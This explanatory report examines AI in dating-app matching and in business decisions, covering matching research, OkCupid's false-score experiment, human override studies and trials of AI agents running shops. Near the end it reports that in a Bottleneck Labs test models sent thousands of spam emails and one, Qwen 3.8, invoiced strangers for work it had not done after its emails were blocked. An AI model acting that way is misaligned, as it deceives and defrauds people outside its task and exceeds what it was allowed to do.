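Bumble has introduced an AI assistant called Bee, and the company's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, has suggested that people's bots could one day date each other on their behalf, according to Begeek's *L’IA transforme le dating, mais ne séduit pas tout le monde* (2026). If this happened, software would do the first round of talking as well as the choosing.

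### Falling revenue and what users want from AI

The companies are adding these features at a difficult time. Global revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time, Marketplace reports, and Bumble is set to leave the stock market after a sale to an investment firm. Match Group, the largest company in the industry, took in $853.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, 1.2% less than a year earlier, and had fewer paying users, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). *Match Group unter Druck* (2026) reports that its revenue fell again in the third quarter, though its profit margins rose. In August, trend.at's *Match-Aktie nach Umsatzprognose unter Druck* (2026) described Match's Hinge app as still growing and its Tinder app as showing signs of stabilising.

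Lower revenue does not necessarily mean that people rely on the apps much less. SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026) reports that 7% of American adults were current users in 2024 and 2025 and 6% in 2026, a change well within the margin of error. Some people keep using the apps without liking them. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, told Marketplace about a bad date with a man whose profile had misstated his job and, she thought, his height. She has never paid for an upgrade and doesn't trust AI, but she plans to keep swiping because the apps still feel essential to dating.

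The many AI features that dating apps have added are better evidence of what companies hope will win users back than of what users have asked for. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of about 1,000 dating app users, nearly half said that AI made no difference to them in creating a profile or talking to matches (Fortune, 2025).

Match Group asked about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 for their views in April and May 2026. In Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026), 47% viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, and 64% could see it helping them in some way. Far fewer wanted help with any particular task:

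| Task | Share who thought AI might help |
|---|---|
| Keeping a conversation going | 27% |
| Building a stronger profile | 27% |
| Starting a conversation | 26% |
| Planning a date | 24% |

Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reported that roughly 64% said AI helps them with the first three of these tasks, more than double the real figures. Match Group's own summary is also generous in describing practical AI as "embraced", since nearly three-quarters of respondents did not choose even the most popular task. The company sells dating services with AI features, so it has an interest in that reading.

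Match Group concludes that singles want help with the hard parts of dating but want to make the connection themselves. The four tasks it lists do not include choosing whom to meet, and respondents may have been thinking of chatbots rather than the software that ranks the profiles they see. Someone who would never let AI write a first message may still send it to a person the software ranked first.

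## Do matching algorithms choose well, and do their users lose anything?

Researchers can partly predict from questionnaires who will be popular on speed dates, but have had almost no success predicting which two people will especially like each other. A dating app can still be useful because it introduces people who would never otherwise have met. It is harder to establish what its users lose. In a survey of 50 countries, people who had met their partner online were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because different kinds of people date online. There is hardly any research on whether users lose the skill of approaching someone in person.

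### Predicting attraction before two people meet

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), studied 350 students who went speed dating in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, they answered a questionnaire on more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values, their own looks and what they wanted in a partner. Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates and rated how much they desired each person on a nine-point scale.

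The researchers split each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5. Ben gives his dates an average of 6, and Laura receives an average of 5.5. Ben is one point keener than average and Laura is half a point more popular, so we would expect him to give her 6.5. If he gives her 8, the other 1.5 points are his special desire for Laura. A company that promises to choose a partner specifically for each user is promising to predict this last part.

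Joel and her colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that researchers did not specify in advance. They also built a model on the first group of students and tested it on the second.

| Part of desire | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of this part the questionnaires explained | Correlation between predicted and actual scores in the second group |
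|---|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others in general | 12–14% | 5–18% | 0.19 |
| How much others desire that person | 23–26% | 18–27% | 0.26 |
| Special desire for one person | 31–36% | −5% to 1% | −0.06 for men, 0.02 for women |

A negative percentage means the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. Multiplying the first two columns of figures and adding the results suggests that the questionnaires explained roughly 5 to 8% of all the variation in desire, mostly through popularity.

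The method might have been flawed, so the researchers ran it again on what the students reported just after each date, and it explained 16 to 29% of special desire. This is a weak check, because the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is nearly the same as desire. A test on artificial data is more convincing. The researchers made desire depend on combinations of two people's traits, and the method detected that dependence.

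The participants were students of about the same age at one university. In a more varied group, age or religion would probably partly predict who likes whom, though an app's filters already deal with much of that. The study also provides little evidence about long-term compatibility. It tested questionnaires, while apps such as Hinge also learn from their users' likes.

Likes may be a poor guide to good dates. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a blog post by a founder of the dating site OkCupid, describes a blind-date app that the company ran for a few months. Users enjoyed their dates about equally whether or not their partner was good-looking, but on the website the same people judged others by looks as much as everyone else did. Software that learns from likes could therefore become very good at predicting likes without getting any better at predicting who will enjoy a date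 together.

### Stated ideals and language models

Later studies have found slightly more that a matching algorithm could use. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. People preferred partners whose pattern of 35 traits was closer to their stated ideal, but the standardised effect was only 0.19, or about 4% of the variation. It fell to 0.11 after the researchers allowed for traits that nearly everybody wants. Both sexes, and women especially, also underestimated how much looks mattered to them.

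A smaller study, *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2023), tracked 208 single people's interest in 1,065 potential partners over seven months. It found modest support for the idea that certain kinds of people suit certain others, but no sign that matching someone's ideals helped. The two studies' results are compatible, since 208 people could easily be too few to reveal an effect as small as 0.11.

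Several teams have since tried language models. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had models play real speed daters, using only what the daters had reported beforehand, and then had another model rate the simulated conversations. When a pair that had matched was compared with one that had not, the matched pair got the higher rating about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 61% without any simulation. The paper also proves that such matching becomes optimal as the models come to imitate people perfectly, but it is unclear whether a short profile contains enough information for that.

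In *CogniPair*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 551 speed daters from the same Columbia University data and reported 77.8% accuracy in predicting matches, compared with 69.1% for a rival method. Accuracy can mislead when matches are uncommon. If one date in five led to a match, a program that always predicted "no match" would be right 80% of the time. *Cognibit* (2026) tested a simpler scoring formula on these data and found that leaving personality similarity out of the formula improved its predictions by 3%.

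A model that reads transcripts of dates predicts how they turn out only slightly better than chance. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 dates from the 2007 events that Joel and her colleagues had also studied. Its ratings correlated with the dates' outcomes at 0.12 to 0.23. It was about as good as human observers at predicting which pairs would exchange contact details, and its ratings added some information to the daters' own predictions.

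Most of these models were small or are now old, and current ones might detect more in a conversation. But if attraction depends on what happens during a first meeting, they would still have difficulty predicting it beforehand.

### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid used a formula to calculate a "match percentage", which it showed its users for each person they looked at. Pairs with high scores had longer conversations and exchanged contact details more often. Although this seemed to prove that the formula worked, Rudder suspected that people might be getting on because the site had told them they would.

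The company therefore told some pairs with a true score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and later told some well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. According to The Society Pages' *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014), in the full test OkCupid took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed them a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time. It then counted how many pairs exchanged four messages, its measure of a real conversation.

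Because the displayed score was random, any difference between pairs with the same true score must come from the display or from chance. People who saw a high score were slightly more likely to write than people who saw a low one. They were also almost twice as likely to send at least four messages, according to the news report *Looking for Love on the Web, as It Experiments With You* (2014). Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". Pairs did best when their true and displayed scores were both high, so the formula seems to have contained some information too.

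The experiment is good evidence that belief in a score can cause some of the success that the score appears to predict. If a company tells pairs that they are recommended, it can't show that its matching works by reporting that those pairs talk more. Hinge's "Most Compatible" label raises the same problem. Hinge could test the label by recommending the same people to some users without it.

Four messages are weak evidence of a relationship, though, and Rudder's post gave no sample sizes in its text. One reader commented that she had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, giving them more of a chance because their score was above 90%, but had not liked them more. People may also warm to someone who they think will like them. *Thinking a date likes you makes you like them more* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a speed-dating study in which people who believed that their dates saw them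 favourably were more interested in those dates. The study did not manipulate those beliefs, so the interest may have come first.

OkCupid did not ask for consent, and many users objected. Unlike the page comparisons that websites constantly run, this test gave people false information about something they cared about. In an interview published as *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder), Rudder said that the company had afterwards notified every user who sent a message under a false score. By that description, users who saw a false low score and decided not to write might never have found out, although they had the most to lose. An outside ethics review, which one commenter suggested, could have raised this problem before the test began.

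### Are couples who met online less satisfied?

In the 50-country survey, Kowal and colleagues compared people who had met their partners online with those who had met offline, in relationships that had begun in 2010 or later. After adjusting for age, sex, social status and length of relationship, they found that the offline group rated their satisfaction at 4.28 out of 5 on average, and the online group at 4.20. The offline group also reported slightly more intimacy, passion and commitment.

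The paper gives two very different sizes for the gap in satisfaction. The regression coefficient of −0.091 is tiny, but the standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.43 would be considerable. A gap of 0.08 points can produce a *d* of 0.43 only if the typical spread of answers is about 0.19 points. But people answered in whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 4.28 must have a spread of at least 0.45. The smaller figure is therefore much more believable. It implies that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who met offline will be more satisfied about 52 or 53 times in 100.

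Selection could easily explain a gap of this size. If insecure people were half a point less satisfied wherever they met their partner, and made up 36% of those who met online but 20% of those who met offline, that alone would produce a difference of 0.08. Kowal and colleagues reweighted their data to make the two groups more alike in age, sex, status and length of relationship, and the gap remained. But they had no measure of personality, self-esteem or attachment style, and they acknowledge that people who choose to date online may differ in these ways.

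The results of other studies differ even in direction. Cacioppo and colleagues found in 2013 that among 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, those who had met online were more satisfied and less likely to have separated. Several later studies found no significant difference, and two from 2024 found better outcomes for couples who had met offline. Kowal and colleagues suggest that dating websites with detailed profiles may have produced better relationships than today's swiping apps. Their data can't test this, because they asked only whether people had met online or "in a traditional way". Someone who met a partner in a comment thread counts as having met online, so the comparison doesn't test matching algorithms.

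### What users may lose

Approaching a stranger takes nerve and some skill, and Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade could apply to it. But no study appears to have tracked people's ability to approach others before and after years of app use. Simply comparing users with non-users would not settle the question, because shy people may prefer apps in the first place. Apps remove the first approach, with its risk of face-to-face rejection, but they leave much of the practice intact, since two people who match still have to meet, talk and find out whether they like each other.

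Rosenfeld and colleagues found in surveys that introductions through friends have declined, though people may have turned to apps partly because their friends had nobody to suggest. A friend who introduces two people usually knows something about both. Kowal and colleagues cite a survey by the dating company eHarmony in which 53% of users admitted to lying in their profile, most often about age, height, weight, job or income. Such lies are harder to keep up among mutual friends. The same paper cites research finding that couples who met online get less support from family and friends, which may make a relationship harder to sustain. These couples also tend to differ more from each other in education, ethnicity and religion. That may cause friction, but it also means people are meeting partners from outside their usual circles.

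Users could learn less about each other before they meet if AI writes their messages. Research that Matz and colleagues review has linked attraction to asking follow-up questions and to two people talking in a similar style. A language model can do both, and readers often cannot tell its writing from a person's, so a funny, attentive message may reveal very little about its sender. Users probably lose more when AI writes whole replies than when it offers an idea for an opening line, as Hinge's feature does.

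No one knows yet how much this affects the dates that follow. What people write may never have revealed much about them. OkCupid once hid the profile text half the time for a small sample of users, and Rudder estimated from their ratings that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of someone. GPT-4 could predict only weakly who would want to meet again, even when given full transcripts of real dates.

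### People with few potential partners nearby

The clearest benefit of dating apps is search, which helps even if the software cannot predict who will fall in love. A straight man who meets 50 single women in a year may find dozens of them open to dating men. If 5% of single men are gay or bisexual, a gay man who meets 50 single men can expect to meet two or three possible partners, and he may not know which ones they are. An app can show him every user within 50 miles who is looking for a man. This probably helps explain why same-sex couples in Rosenfeld and colleagues' survey were much more likely than heterosexual couples to have met online.

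People in rural areas, older people who are single again and members of small religious groups could gain in the same way, but the evidence for them is less consistent. Kowal and colleagues found that rural people were no more likely than city people to have met their partner online, contrary to some earlier research. A small town may have too few app users for the apps to help much. The study also found no difference by sexual orientation, but it included only about 300 gay and lesbian respondents with partners across all 50 countries. All of them came from online panels.

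### Failures that users cannot see

A user can tell that a date went badly, but not whether a better ranking would have led to a better date. In the earlier example, a user sees 1,500 of the 5,000 people who fit the filters. If 50 of the 5,000 would make a good partner, a random order would show the user about 15 of them. A good ranking might show 30, and a bad one 7. In all three cases the user sees many unsuitable people and a few suitable ones, and can't see what a different ranking would have shown.

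To find out whether a ranking helps, a company could show some users profiles in random order and ask everyone a year later whether they were in a relationship and how happy they were. Outsiders can't run this trial without the company's cooperation. OkCupid ran a similar experiment, but it changed the scores people saw and measured only messages.

Users who suspect the ranking puts them at a disadvantage often try to influence it. Kowal and colleagues cite research on people who test different photos, answers and swiping patterns, hoping to become more visible. Not knowing the rules left them feeling more helpless and distracted them from the people they were trying to meet.

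### Taking back control, and what the company wants

Users can take back control by loosening their filters, ignoring the recommendations, asking friends for introductions, or deleting the app. If they only loosen their filters, the software still determines the order in which profiles appear. If they delete the app, they choose for themselves, but their chances of meeting someone depend on what other people do. If most single people in a city look for partners on their phones, someone who goes to a bar instead may find fewer people there who expect a stranger to talk to them. Leaving is hardest for those who had few potential partners around them to begin with.

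A matching company's interests only partly overlap with its users'. Joel and her colleagues note that people typically pay for matching because companies claim to offer partners uniquely suited to them, so companies have a reason to sound more certain than the research justifies. They may also earn less if they succeed quickly. If a user pays $20 a month and better matching leads to a relationship after four months instead of eight, the company earns $80 instead of $160, and it may lose the new partner's payments too. It would need about twice as many new customers to make up the difference. But happy couples recommend apps to their friends, and an app that never worked would lose its users, so this incentive does not prove that any company holds back good matches.

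A company can also unintentionally steer users away from what they want, because it improves what it can measure. OkCupid judged its formula by messages, the length of conversations and exchanges of contact details, all of which happen on the site. The reader who had gone on the dull dates suggested that OkCupid ask people, a few weeks after they met, what they thought of each other. That would take longer and cost more, and the people who had found a partner might no longer be on the site to answer.

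## Which business decisions do machines make?

Unlike dating app users, who still pick whom to like, firms let software alone make many small, repeated decisions, such as how much to bid for an advertisement. People usually still make larger decisions, such as whom to hire, though often with recommendations from software. Since 2025, a few companies have also let AI agents run small businesses, most of which have lost money.

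### Advice, veto and full delegation

A machine can advise, decide unless someone objects, or decide alone. When it advises, nothing happens until a person acts. At the insurer Liberty Mutual, for example, claims adjusters explore scenarios with AI and can override its suggestions, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. A machine that decides unless someone objects might send an order to the supplier at six o'clock if the manager hasn't changed it by then.

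The difference matters most when the manager is not paying attention, because nothing is delivered under an advisory system, whereas whatever the software chose is delivered if the manager only has a veto.

A manager who can veto every decision may also lack the time to review them all. If a supermarket reorders 20,000 products a day, a manager who spends ten seconds on each would need more than 55 hours to check one day's orders. If the software flags the most unusual 1%, the manager needs about 33 minutes, but the software then determines which decisions a person sees.

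The table is a rough map, since firms differ and many combine several arrangements.

| Decision | Typical arrangement | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | Machine decides alone or unless someone objects | Which products to sell, and unusual orders |
| Pricing | Machine advises, or decides alone within limits | The highest and lowest acceptable price |
| Credit | Machine decides clear cases alone | The lending rules, and unclear cases |
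| Hiring | Machine advises | Whom to interview and employ |
| Trading | Machine decides alone | The strategy and the limits on losses |
| Advertising | Machine decides alone | The budget and the goal |

Stock ordering was fully automated early on. The Economist reported in 2017 that software at Otto, a German online retailer, bought about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention. Google auctions advertising space when someone searches, which happens too fast for a person to approve each bid, and the company has said that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. Trading firms' software also places and cancels orders in fractions of a second.

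The American lending platform Upstart reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went through without human involvement on its side. This figure covers only completed loans, so it doesn't show how many refusals were automatic.

Pricing is more mixed. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines' president said that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that the airline aimed for 20% by the end of the year. After US senators objected, Delta replied that its analysts oversee the software's recommendations. If so, the software advises on fares rather than deciding them.

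It is hard to tell how many hiring decisions machines make. In a survey of British business leaders for the software company Confluent, 27% used AI for hiring and firing, according to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*. That could mean asking a chatbot to compare two CVs or letting software reject most applicants before anyone reads their applications. In the second case, a manager still picks the new employee, but the software alone makes the earlier rejections.

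Firms tend to leave decisions entirely to machines when there are many to make quickly and a single mistake would do the firm little harm. Deloitte recommends a similar rule, taken from Amazon, of deciding quickly when a choice is easy to reverse and carefully when it is not. But a mistake that does the firm little harm can seriously harm someone else, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan.

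### One stock order worked through

Stock ordering is a good decision to examine because a simple version has an exact answer. Suppose a shop buys an item for $6 and sells it for $10, and leftovers are worthless. Daily demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. How many should the shop order?

The shop gains $4 on each item it sells and loses $6 on each one it doesn't. Demand reaches 80 about 84% of the time, so the expected gain on the 80th item is 0.84 × $4 − 0.16 × $6, or about $2.40. The 110th item has only a 31% chance of selling and an expected loss of about $2.90.

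The shop should keep adding items until the expected gain falls to zero. Write *F* for the probability that demand falls short of the order, so that the last item goes unsold. At the best order,

4 × (1 − *F*) = 6 × *F*, so *F* = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4.

The critical ratio is the profit lost by ordering one too few, divided by the sum of that and the cost of ordering one too many. Here it is 40%. On a normal curve, 40% of outcomes lie below the point 0.253 standard deviations under the average. With average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is therefore 100 − 0.253 × 20, or about 95.

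An order of 95 gives an expected daily profit of about $323, compared with $263 for an order of 120. A manager might still think 95 is too low, because it is below average demand and the shop will sell out on about 60% of days. The arithmetic is right for these inputs, so the manager could sensibly dispute only the inputs.

| What the manager knows | Changed input | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the software lacks | None | 95 |
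| A café will buy leftovers for $4 each | An unsold item costs $2 instead of $6 | 109 |
| Disappointed customers shop elsewhere afterwards | A missed sale costs $9 instead of $4 | 105 |
| A street festival is tomorrow | Average demand is 130 instead of 100 | 125 |
| Demand has become erratic | The standard deviation is 40 instead of 20 | 90 |

Some of these inputs matter much more than others. Ordering 100 instead of 95 on an ordinary day costs about $2.50 in expected profit, while ordering 95 on the day of the festival costs about $66. Managers therefore do best to focus on days when they know something that the sales records cannot contain.

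Sales records may also understate demand. If the shop orders 95 items a day and sells out, the till shows 95 sales even if 120 people wanted one. Recorded sales then average about 89 a day, although demand averages 100. Software that treated sales as demand would lower the next daily orders to about 84, and the shop would sell out more often and record even fewer sales. Better systems correct for this. A manager can ask whether theirs does without being able to do the calculation, but someone who has only ever approved the software's orders may not have learned to ask.

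### What executives tell surveys

Executives make fewer and larger decisions than a stock system does, and surveys seem to disagree about how many of these they leave to AI. In Confluent's survey, 62% of leaders used AI for most of their decisions. Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. But in a survey by the software company Workato and Harvard Business Review, only 6% of technology leaders fully trusted AI agents to handle essential processes from start to finish (Kulp, *But is that real work?*, 2025).

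| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confluent, 2026 | 200 British chief executives and other top managers | Using AI for most decisions | 62% | Software that supplies live data |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Executives, number not given | Regularly using AI to support decisions | 60% | Consulting |
| Workato and Harvard Business Review, 2025 | More than 600 technology leaders | Fully trusting agents with essential processes | 6% | Software that connects and coordinates agents |

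These results are compatible because the questions cover different uses of AI. The same executive could ask a chatbot about most decisions, count this as regular support and still refuse to let an agent run the payroll alone. Workato's other answers are consistent with this: 43% trusted agents only with routine tasks, 39% delegated supervised work or complex work outside the core business, and 8% did not trust them with business operations at all.

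The 62% is also a share of leaders, not of decisions. If those leaders consulted AI on 60% of their decisions and the others consulted it on 10%, AI would have had some part in about 41% of all their decisions, and might not have made any of them.

ITPro reports that leaders use AI "to make the majority of their decisions", which suggests more delegation than the survey can establish. *The AI influence* (Milburn, 2026) reports that they "rely on" AI for most decisions. The two articles also differ on the meaning of a 79% figure. ITPro reports that 79% of leaders trust AI to help with complex decisions, while *The AI influence* reports that for 79%, confidence in AI depends on the quality of the data.

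The samples and sponsors are further reasons for caution. Even if Confluent had picked its 200 leaders at random, the 62% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Deloitte and its research partner surveyed more than 9,000 business and personnel leaders in 89 countries. They also ran separate surveys of executives, managers and workers, and Deloitte does not say how many executives the 60% is based on. All three sponsors sell something that their findings make more attractive. For example, 91% of the leaders in Confluent's survey said they would feel more confident in AI if it had real-time data, which Confluent's software provides.

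More worryingly, Confluent found that 70% of the leaders doubt themselves when AI's advice conflicts with their own judgement, and 46% now rely on AI more than on colleagues. Milburn adds that 65% report less collaborative decision-making since they began using AI. Doubting oneself is sensible if the machine is usually right, so these answers alone do not demonstrate over-reliance. But a leader who consults colleagues less weakens one of the checks on the machine's advice.

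Official figures are much lower. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 23% of businesses were using some form of AI in late September 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large firms, the share was 55%. The official surveys use much larger and more representative samples, but most of the firms they count are small, whereas surveys of executives tend to reach bigger companies. A director may also use a chatbot that the person filling in the government's form doesn't know about.

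Neither kind of survey measures automated decisions well. The official figures count a firm as an AI user if it only uses AI to transcribe meetings, but may leave out a firm whose stock system follows a fixed formula. Executives can't report reliably on the most automated decisions because they never see the individual orders, bids and small loans that software handles. Firms that report no AI use could therefore still depend heavily on machines.

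### AI agents in charge of prices and purchases

Ordering and bidding systems each make one kind of decision, but an AI agent running a business has to make many kinds and fit them together. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has run most of the public trials of such agents. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It must find suppliers, negotiate and set prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and some deliveries arrive late. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs.

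Agents have done worse with real customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives the most detailed account of such a business, describing shops that a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran in the company's offices. The agent set prices but had to check with a person before buying anything, because Anthropic gave it no way to pay.

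The first version of the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and showed it what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. After these changes, the agent rarely had a losing week, partly because customers had begun to tire of haggling.

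Anthropic also tried putting a second agent in charge of the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, which limited how well one could check the other. Neither objected, for example, to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance. An employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

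Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini, made more basic purchasing mistakes at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), drawing on the company's own account, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and that on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

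Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When earlier orders dropped out of this window, the agent could no longer take them into account. Ordinary stock software avoids this problem because it keeps a count of what the shop has. The agent could arrange the electricity, advertise for staff and get a permit for outdoor seating, which such software can't do, but it was worse at tracking stock, a routine task that firms automated long ago.

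### Whole businesses under an AI agent

The café has not covered its costs. It took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. In November it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café earned, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

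At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna, based on Claude, chooses the products and prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes. It started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to a visiting SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a broader test of current models. Each of three models started five online businesses of its own choosing with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for each of the 15 businesses.

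| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 sold $698 worth of goods and services, mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but advertised heavily. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that 1.7% of the clicks on its advertisements led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Claude's revenue and losses imply costs of about $1,700. At the 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, still just short of breaking even. None of these figures include the cost of running the models.

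The test also lasted only 77 hours. Few people could make a new business profitable in that time, and Andon Labs had no human teams do the same task for comparison. The results show that current models do not make quick profits unaided, but are weak evidence about how the same businesses would do over a year.

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, found more harmful behaviour. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a phone app with 61 users. It gained five users, earned nothing and lost $447. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers a total of $12,431. Most of that came from Qwen 3.8, which, after email providers blocked its messages, sent invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck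 Labs cancelled the invoices, but if no one had been watching, strangers could have paid them.

These agents had less independence than the phrase "AI-run business" suggests. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says no humans make decisions at its shop and café, according to Fortune (2026), and the café's agent did interview applicants by phone and make job offers. But Andon Labs legally employs the staff. The San Francisco agent had lost track of its own attendance policy before it dealt with a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

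Staff also make up for the agents' mistakes. Felix Carson, a clerk at the San Francisco shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. If the agent stopped working, Carson could probably keep the shop open. A supermarket would find it much harder to replace software that reorders 20,000 products a day, although that software does far less than the agent.

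## Does a human reviewer improve automated business decisions?

In field studies, people who reviewed automated business decisions improved them mainly when they had information the system lacked, such as how well a new product was likely to sell. Reviewers without such information often made results worse. Laws that require human review cannot ensure that reviewers have this information.

### Two opposite errors

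Reviewers can reject good advice or accept bad advice, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence of both. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that people discount AI when it is right. In the same year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the work was within the AI's abilities. On a task just outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

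The override rate reveals neither error. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 of them are right. Two managers each override 50.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Well-informed manager | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Manager who overrides at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Both managers override 5% of recommendations, but one removes 30 errors and the other adds 40. When there are only two options, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. This is difficult when the software is right nine times in ten, because a person with no special knowledge who overrides it will usually be rejecting a correct answer.

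A firm therefore has to compare overrides with what happened afterwards. This is often impossible for individual decisions, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. But the firm can check whether managers who override most get better or worse results than the others.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li made this comparison at 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred. The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 people they hired after testing began.

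The researchers mainly measured how long new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and half of the workers left within about 99 days. The firms had introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could estimate its effect. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. In their model, managers make more exceptions if they are biased or if they have better private information. If information were the only reason, the managers who made the most exceptions should have hired the people who stayed longest.

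Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average instead hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after adjustment for location and applicant mix. The test was also less effective where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one where the rate was a standard deviation higher.

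Managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Where the firms recorded output per hour, it was no higher for managers who made more exceptions.

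The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it. The result may not apply to skilled jobs, where an interview could reveal more. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

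### Merchants who knew more than the software

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a randomised trial at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing underperforming products from stores, and its buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*.

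The average combines very different results for different products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the more than 30,000 products in the trial.

For new parts, the buyers had a source of information that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer has almost no sales records for those parts. But the manufacturers who supply the dealerships also supply the retailer, and its buyers often talked to them about what was selling. The buyers had little to add for a part that had been on sale for ten years, because the software already had a long sales record for it.

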